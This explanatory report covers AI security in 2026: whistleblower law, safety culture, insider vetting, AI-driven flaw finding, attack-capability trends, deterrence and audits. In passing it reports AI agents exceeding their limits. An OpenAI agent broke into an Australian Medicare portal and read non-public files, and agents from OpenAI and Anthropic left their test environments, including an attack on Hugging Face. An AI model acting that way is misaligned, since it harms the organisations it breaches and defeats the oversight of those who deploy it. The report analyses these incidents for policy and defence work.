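Whistleblowing has changed the most, because the law now covers part of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

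Few security problems obviously threaten a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But large developers must also publish and follow a description of how they protect unreleased weights. A security engineer can therefore report a company for breaking its own published rules, although a company that commits to very little leaves her few violations to report.

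The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor who notices something strange in the server room isn't covered. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and the EU's AI Act extends existing European whistleblower rules to breaches of the act. Letting employees report safely to a regulator may also help keep secrets, since they are then less likely to give documents to a journalist.

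### Does a good safety culture prevent accidents?

The nuclear industry adopted the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Researchers usually measure it by asking staff how much their employer values safety and comparing the answers with accident records.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites. Serious accidents at these sites are extremely rare, so the researchers looked at more common signs of trouble, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors and inspection findings. Survey scores were related to several of these, in the same year or the year after. Two of the researchers worked for the regulator and the third for the industry's own institute.

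Morrow and colleagues also summarise studies that pooled results from many workplaces. These studies found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that accidents fall exactly in line with rising culture scores. Squaring these correlations shows that culture might account for about 5% to 15% of the variation in accident rates. That share is modest but not negligible for something a company can change without buying new equipment.

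Studies that follow workplaces over time are less consistent. In one five-year study, how safely staff behaved predicted the next year's accidents, but their survey scores did not. In another, scores predicted minor injuries over the following five months. The link may also exist partly because injuries lower scores, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt naturally think less of their employer's attitude to safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that past injuries predicted an organisation's survey scores better than the scores predicted injuries.

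Safety culture has been studied more in medicine, but the results are no clearer. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that better safety culture scores were associated with less harm from treatment in 76% of them. But this count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and an earlier review that pooled ten studies found no significant link. A study of 62 American emergency units also found no significant link between scores and preventable harm. Units with better scores did record more near misses that staff had intercepted, either because staff caught more mistakes or because they wrote more of them down.

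This research is hard to apply to AI companies because there are so few of them. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With five companies, it would have to reach about 0.88, more than twice the strongest correlation with accidents in the pooled studies. Researchers would do better to compare teams within companies.

Security also differs from safety in ways that make culture harder to study. Operators of a nuclear plant know when its reactor has shut down, but a company may never learn that a spy has copied its weights, so having no known thefts can mean good security or poor detection. Spies can also look for the most careless team, whereas accidents aren't targeted, so a company's average score for security culture may matter less than its worst team's score.

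### Ninety-two days from breach to prime minister

The year's best-documented example of bad news being reported slowly began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from e-mails and text messages released to parliament in November.

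| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the portal goes offline | 4 |
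| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, which partly explains the delay in finding it. The delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and called its response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better before telling anyone. It then sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

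In OpenAI's favour, it reported a breach that the affected agency had missed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach otherwise. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over US$500,000 a day on AI models that helped with the review.

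The Australian government was slow too, and commercial pressure can't explain its nine-day delay because it had no competitors. Its staff rated the incident "low impact" and spent days checking it before telling the Prime Minister's office. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The delay looks more like the result of an ordinary wish to be sure before telling superiors.

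### What else the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's record is mixed. In August it published an account of its own failings and reassigned about 150 engineers. Reassigning that many people is better evidence of change than an apology, because it takes them away from other work. But in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

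Employees also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". This shows that some staff are willing to raise concerns together, which is less risky than doing so alone. But the letter is poor evidence about how well their employers listen, since employees might not sign if they can already get a launch delayed from the inside, or if they fear their company will punish criticism.

### The Google engineer

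Colleagues who speak up can also help catch insiders. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose conviction Gekker and colleagues cite, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports that he uploaded them to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card several times while he was in China, to make it seem he was at the office.

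The Ding case is weaker evidence of state espionage than it was when the agenda came out in July. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August a judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. His seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives his sentence as one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

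Stricter vetting when Google hired Ding would probably not have stopped him. He joined in 2019, and prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. An alarm triggered by his year of uploads to a private account might have stopped him, and so might a colleague who asked why an intern was using someone else's badge.

### What vetting costs

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government security clearances for AI company staff who handle weights, training data or secret methods. Ordinary employers check little more than criminal records and previous jobs. A clearance investigation also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media, and it may include a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues want companies to repeat the checks periodically, which suits the Ding case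 better than a single check at hiring. They also mention North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs in the US. A thorough identity check at hiring should help in such cases.

They say much less about the drawbacks, apart from a warning that overly strict rules can slow research and put off talented people. The loss of privacy from background checks is considerable. An employee who expects investigators to ask about mental health treatment may avoid seeking it. The files are also worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

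Security vetting would burden foreign researchers most. The US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring full clearances would exclude many of the people who build American AI systems. Gekker and colleagues suggest that companies could instead use selected parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence. That avoids the citizenship rule, but a researcher with parents in China would still attract more suspicion than one with parents in the United States, even if neither had done anything wrong.

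Even an accurate vetting check would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose 2,000 employees have access to a company's secrets and two of them are spies. A check that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would probably find both spies, along with about 100 innocent colleagues. If only 100 people had access, the same check would wrongly flag about five. It therefore makes sense to reduce access before expanding vetting.

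Vetting can also discourage the reporting it depends on. Gekker and colleagues want employees to come forward when a suspicious stranger contacts them, but an employee who fears losing her clearance, and with it her job, has a reason to keep quiet. A company could reduce this problem by promising that nobody will lose access merely for reporting such contact.

### Can culture be a research priority?

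A sceptic could say that culture follows incentives. A company that loses customers whenever it delays a launch will find reasons not to delay, even if its staff have taken an ethics course. Money spent on studying culture would then be better spent on changing incentives, for instance through laws that require companies to report incidents. Anthropic's abandoned pledge fits this argument well. The Medicare case partly fits it too, since a legal deadline could have shortened OpenAI's delay without changing anyone's attitude.

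But incentives leave companies some freedom. Anthropic competes in the same market as OpenAI, and it published its review of its agents' break-ins nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic had far fewer runs to check. A reporting deadline also matters only once somebody inside the company decides there is something to report. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which shows that this doesn't always happen.

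Parts of an organisation's culture can be measured and audited. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this without having to ask anyone about their attitudes to safety. Morrow and colleagues explain that NRC inspectors can record an underlying cause for each problem they find, such as poor control of maintenance work. Four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months count as a theme, and the NRC steps in if it doubts that the plant is dealing with it. The NRC also tracks complaints from workers, because a sudden rise may mean that they no longer trust the plant's own channels for raising concerns. Similarly, an auditor at an AI company could count incidents in which somebody saw a warning and didn't pass it on.

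Counts of reported security problems are easy to manipulate, since a company that punishes people for reporting problems will have fewer reports. Drills are harder to fake. An auditor could send a realistic warning to a company's public security address, or give one to a junior engineer, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can shut the system down. Researchers could then test changes, such as giving half of a company's teams a direct line to the head of security and comparing the times a few months later. These experiments would be cheap, and they make a better case for studying culture than ethics courses or statements of principle do, though a faster warning is only indirect evidence that a company will have fewer break-ins.

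## Should AI be used to secure other software first?

A faster warning doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. Some people in the field would rather spend the money on having AI find and repair flaws in widely used software, which AI companies also rely on. For example, OpenAI's agents could not have left their test environment in July 2026 by the route they took if someone had first repaired the flaws in its package service.

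In 2018, Brundage and colleagues proposed, among other measures, the "coordinated use of AI for public-good security." Free software is a public good in the economic sense, because whoever repairs it protects all its users and can't charge them for it. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to let attackers tailor attacks to each of a great many victims. AI could likewise let defenders thoroughly review much more code, which used to require scarce experts. The paper left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

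In the 2026 agenda, the experts ranked AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance. By then there was a lot of evidence on using AI to find and repair flaws, but less on using it to write code without them.

### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real free software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

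The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is a better sign of how they would do outside a contest. They produced patches for 11 of these. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were for Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but the presentation shows that this is the cost per successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, since bug bounties can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

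The teams then turned to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in the first month Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

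Anthropic also used its models to search free software, and there the numbers show where the work piles up. These are the counts that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
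| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 14%, counting only the more serious flaws. Anthropic explained then that many reports were recent and that it expected many more patches soon. Maintainers did patch more flaws after that, but the number of reports grew just as fast.

Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

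Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September, while the company's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count.

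If both dashboard figures are right, maintainers patched about 200 flaws in the two months to November. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years, though some will turn out to be false alarms.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a fair reason, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the finding. But the fingerprints can't show today whether a flaw is real or serious.

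### How fast attack capability is growing

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the same skills from the attacker's side. It estimates how long human experts need for various hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, which means growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

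The estimate has weak points. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a patient attacker could do. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and a 50% success rate, found roughly the same pace, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

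AISI has also built simulated company networks for models to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, has up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

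AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks unaided, because many companies are less careful than the designers of Zero Energy.

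### Who gains from faster discovery?

Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own source code, which attackers often don't have, before it sells the program. Defenders may also get the best models first. Anthropic hopes that this will eventually give them "a permanent advantage".

But the head start may be short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks.

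Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the patch. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and a defender's model finds a serious flaw in it on day 3. Checking and reporting the flaw takes a week. Writing the patch takes two more weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws, so the patch comes out on day 24. Hospitals test updates before installing them, so assume that every 30 days, half of the hospitals still unprotected install the patch.

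One way to measure the danger is in hospital-days, where one hospital-day means that one hospital is open to attack for one day by someone who knows about the flaw. If half the remaining hospitals install the patch every *h* days, the exposure after its release is

1,000 × *h* ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1,443 × *h* hospital-days

With *h* = 30, that is about 43,000. If attackers also found the flaw on day 3, the 21 days before the patch add another 21,000.

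| When attackers learn of the flaw | Half of the remaining hospitals install the patch every | Hospitals exposed at that point | Total hospital-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, by their own search | 30 days | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Day 3, by their own search | 15 days | 1,000 | 43,000 |
| Day 183, by their own search | 30 days | 25 | 1,100 |
| Day 25, by studying the patch | 30 days | 977 | 42,000 |
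| Day 25, by studying the patch | 1 day | 500 | 700 |

If attackers get an equally good model six months after defenders do, almost every hospital will have installed the patch by the time attackers find the flaw. But the patch can reveal the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a free program, see what changed and work out why. An attacker who does this hardly has to search, so most of the benefit of the head start disappears.

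Better models for both sides don't help either. If defenders and attackers both found the flaw on day 1 instead of day 3, the patch would come two days sooner, but so would the attacks. Faster installation helps in every row, which fits the NCSC's advice to patch within hours instead of days. Patching that quickly is hard for a hospital, where a faulty update can stop equipment that patients need.

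There is little sign yet that software will run out of serious flaws. In early 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Soon afterwards Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and fixed 271 more. Each stronger model may find more flaws in software that seemed to have been fully searched.

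The case for putting this work first is therefore better for fixing vulnerabilities than for finding them. Another $10 million spent on finding them would mostly add to maintainers' backlogs, while the same money could fund maintainers, automated patch testing and work to make updates easier to install. Even with perfect software, AI companies would still face prompt injection, distillation and bribed employees.

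### Code that never needs a patch

Secure code generation prevents flaws from being written, so nobody has to install patches for them. Gekker and colleagues worry that AI could instead write so much code that insecure habits spread faster than people can review the code.

The best-known measurement of security flaws in AI-written code is an old one, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, in 89 programming situations where mistakes are common and dangerous. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a security flaw. The rate for everyday code was probably lower, because the researchers chose risky situations. They also didn't compare Copilot with human programmers.

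Two later experiments did compare people with and without an assistant, with different results. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2022) gave 58 students a task in C and found at most a small increase in serious flaws among those with an assistant. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of the current rate.

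A model that can find flaws in other people's code can also check its own code before anyone runs it. Whether that makes AI-written software safer overall depends on how much more code people produce. If AI halves the number of flaws per thousand lines but companies write three times as many lines, they end up with 50% more flaws.

### From capabilities to harm

Counts of flaws and doubling times don't measure how much harm a repair prevents. Gekker and colleagues propose implications analysis, research that traces how a particular hacking ability leads to real-world damage. Their example is WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in 2017, locking computers and demanding a ransom. The damage came from a leaked hacking tool combined with North Korea's aims, the state of the British health service's computers and the rise of Bitcoin as a way to collect ransoms. Someone who studied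 only the technical flaw would have missed most of these factors.

The work would start with a database that consistently records what past attackers could do, what they wanted, how well the victim defended itself and what happened. Researchers would then look for bottlenecks. Suppose a gang can break into 100 companies a month but has the staff to negotiate with only five. A model that doubles the number of break-ins would earn the gang nothing extra, while one that negotiates could multiply its income by 20. Governments could use such findings to decide which abilities to test for and how capable a model must be before they act.

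Without this research, it is hard to rank software repair against other work. Maintainers patched 629 flaws, of which attackers would have used about six if they use one in 100, or 63 if they use one in ten. The number of attacks prevented could also be close to zero, if attackers move on to other flaws. The experts who ranked secure code fifth had to guess at numbers like these.

They rated implications analysis itself much lower in importance, perhaps because it doesn't stop attacks directly. Gekker and colleagues claim only that it could improve on intuition, not that it could predict the effects of a new capability exactly.

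Glasswing could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic publishes the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, so researchers could count how many of them attackers then use against organisations that haven't updated. The count would probably be too high, because publication attracts attackers, but it would put an upper limit on a number that is now a guess.

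## What can policy do that technical research cannot?

A hospital that leaves a finished patch uninstalled for a month needs staff, money or a rule requiring installation, not more research. Gekker and colleagues see the same problem across AI security, where cost or a shortage of skilled people can delay the use of existing fixes. OpenAI, for instance, already had monitoring software that might have caught its agents in July 2026, but it wasn't running on those tests.

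People who would put policy first also argue that companies pay for security but suffer only part of the harm when it fails, and that no company can match a hostile state alone. Those who would put technical work first reply that a law can require only what engineers can build and inspectors can check.

### Why a well-run company spends too little

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign spy agency. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. A security programme costing $300 million a year would cut the risk to 1%.

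- The company's yearly gain is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million.
- The gain to everyone, including the company, is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

The programme is worth more than it costs, yet the company's managers would turn it down. These figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever outsiders bear most of the damage. A rule that binds every developer also keeps a careful company from falling behind careless competitors.

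Governments can protect AI systems in ways that companies can't, however much they spend. They have classified intelligence about who is attacking, run counterintelligence operations, and can negotiate with other states or sanction them.

### When the law runs ahead of the engineers

No developer could currently comply with a law that required them to stop all prompt injection. The EU has had a milder version of this problem with its AI Act, which sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. National authorities were also late, so the delay was only partly technical.

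The EU's rules for general-purpose models also came before the tests. A voluntary code of practice tells developers how to comply, but it didn't specify how to test a model, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The EU's AI Office has since hired a group led by the consultancy Capgemini to develop tests of models' hacking ability and methods for checking compliance.

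### Making theft a bad bargain

The deterrence strategy that experts ranked first in 2026 would consist of two documents. A mostly secret one would set out how American officials should respond to acts such as stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre or coercing a researcher. A short public one would warn other governments of consequences, such as sanctions, without specifying which. Gekker and colleagues note that no US government office currently has the job of writing them.

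The experts disagreed more about deterrence than about most projects. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.12 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. Sharing government intelligence with AI companies scored almost as high for importance with a standard deviation of only 0.67, so it is closer to being the group's shared choice.

A simple calculation shows what deterrence needs. Suppose a stolen model is worth $2 billion to a foreign government and the sanctions would cost it $5 billion. The chance that it will pay that price is

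chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance that the US acts

If these are 50%, 90% and 50%, their product is 22.5% and the expected cost is about $1.1 billion, so the theft is worthwhile. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected cost would rise to just over $2 billion, and the theft would no longer be worthwhile.

Gekker and colleagues argue that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, though critics often call this step, known as attribution, the weak point of deterrence. Proving it in public is harder, which makes it easier for the accused government to deny responsibility. Officials would therefore have to decide in advance whether to act on evidence they can't publish. For model weights, detection may be the bigger problem, since the government can't attribute a theft that the company never notices.

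The closest precedent had mixed results. In September 2015, after the US threatened sanctions, the US and China agreed not to hack companies for commercial secrets. The security firm FireEye reported a year later that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It also didn't cover spying for national security, and a government could easily argue that stealing a frontier model's weights belongs in that category.

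A public threat could also backfire by revealing to spies which assets matter most. This seems a minor risk for weights, which are already known to be valuable, but a list of protected training methods would help spies decide what to steal.

### Sharing warnings

Banks, energy companies and hospitals already share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). With an ISAC for AI, a developer that discovered an attack on the service supplying its software packages could send a description to the centre. The centre's staff would remove the developer's name and trade secrets and alert the other members, who could check their own systems the same day. Government agencies could add warnings from classified intelligence, reworded to protect sources.

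Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in banking, because there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess who sent a report. Companies may also worry about lawsuits, or about breaking competition law by meeting their rivals. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for reports made in good faith and clear limits on what members may discuss. They also point out that the centre would need strong security, since its files would describe its members' weaknesses.

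The 2026 incidents are decent evidence that sharing information about incidents and warning signs helps. Anthropic found its own agents' break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If OpenAI had shared its warning signs from late May, Anthropic might have started looking almost two months earlier.

Legal deadlines can speed up reporting. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* describes reporting duties that took effect on 11 September 2026 under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of digital products must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a product flaw that attackers are exploiting, and a fuller report within 72 hours. By comparison, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

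### Who does what at three in the morning

A response playbook sets out each person's job before an incident happens. If a developer suspects that someone has tampered with a model, it might stop further training, cut off customers' access and return to an earlier copy known to be safe. The playbook names the person who can order these steps without waiting for a meeting, lists whom to notify, and gives customers instructions for disconnecting the model from their own systems.

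The experts rated playbooks low in importance, but playbooks take little effort to write. Even a basic one might have got OpenAI's Medicare warning to the right address. Exercises are a good way to find wrong contact details, because someone has to call the numbers in the playbook.

### Paying for the expensive parts

A data centre that can resist the most capable states costs far more than a playbook, which is the main argument for joint public-private investment. Gekker and colleagues describe several forms it could take:

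- The Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear material, could provide secure sites.
- Government hackers could test a company's defences with methods that no private red team has.
- The government could subsidise security, or promise to buy AI services only from developers that reach a certain security level.

A promise to buy tamper-resistant AI chips may be the most useful of these policies for hardware. Chipmakers have little reason to design such chips until someone wants them, and AI companies can't order chips that don't exist.

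Taxpayers could end up paying rich companies for protection they would have bought anyway. A government could avoid much of this by paying only for measures beyond RAND's third or fourth security level, which Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach with their own money. Political continuity is a harder problem. Contracts for partnerships of this kind often run for more than 20 years, but the American government can change every four years and a frontier model may be out of date within a year. There is also little direct evidence on how well these partnerships work, since the early ones with the Energy Department's laboratories have focused on using AI for science.

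### Turning "adequate" into a number

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about what that means. A standard can replace such words with something they can measure, as in these invented examples:

| Vague rule | Rule that an auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights adequately | Physical equipment limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second |
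| Restrict access | No more than 50 people can read the weights, and each needs a colleague's approval |
| Watch for intruders | The security team gets an alert within five minutes of any attempt to copy the weights |

As a first step, Gekker and colleagues propose a grid with the parts of an AI system, such as hardware, networks, models and data, along one side and security aims, such as isolation and supervision, along the other. Filling in the boxes would show which protections apply where and which boxes nobody has considered.

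A standard that sets exact numbers needs regular revision. For example, a traffic limit that protects today's models may be too high once thieves learn to compress weights further. The people who write standards also need to know how real attacks work, and only a fraction of those attacks become public, which is another reason for governments and companies to share what they know.

### What Enron can teach AI auditors

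A standard without an audit is only a promise, and some audits are little better. Gekker and colleagues draw comparisons with three other industries.

**Finance.** The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after hiding huge financial problems in accounts that their auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to oversee auditors. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required them to rotate the partners in charge.

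After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear regulators gradually moved from checking every rule equally to concentrating on the failures that would be most dangerous.

The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government review later examined the regulator's oversight.

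The Enron case is the most relevant to AI security, where a few firms have most of the expertise. If Irregular, which ran the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, also audited Anthropic, it would partly be judging its own work. A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's would make such firms choose, for each client, between testing and auditing. Gekker and colleagues also recommend separating audits from advice.

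Boeing's case shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company's experts because it has too few of its own. The national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

Companies can also pass audits without becoming more secure. If auditors count how many employees have taken a security course, the company will send everyone on the course but may still leave a server unprotected. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The best remedy is to test security directly, for instance by trying to break in without warning, because the easiest way to pass such a test is to improve security.

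AI audits are harder than financial audits. Accountants check books against settled rules, and a company with false accounts tends to run out of money eventually, which exposes the auditor's mistake. If a spy copies an AI company's model weights, the company may carry on as before, so the auditor's mistake may never be discovered.

### The law in December 2026

Four measures show the range of what governments now require or request from frontier developers:

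| Measure | Force | Main security provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | For the most capable models: adequate protection of the model and its computers, testing with simulated attacks, reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and report some incidents |
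| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Controls to stop models hacking, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The EU has the strongest powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Act lets the European Commission inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take the model off the European market, but it wouldn't recover stolen weights.

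The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Outside contractors can help, but two of the three members of the new testing group are consulting firms, so the office will need rules about which clients they may have. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office made its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

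It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests under real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubted that the act applied, but a Commission official thought it could if an escaped model affected the European market. The exemption is a serious gap for security because a developer's newest and most valuable weights are usually unreleased.

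California's law has a different gap, because it counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency that quietly used a stolen model for its own research would probably cause neither. The EU's voluntary code is better on this point, since its signatories agree to report serious breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

Two state bills address who checks developers. Illinois' SB 315 relies on annual audits, which suit things that change slowly, such as staff vetting, but can't show whether a test environment is still secure a week later. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed having state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return. This could bring in more expertise than the state can hire, but if developers choose their certifier, the certifiers have a reason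 to be lenient.

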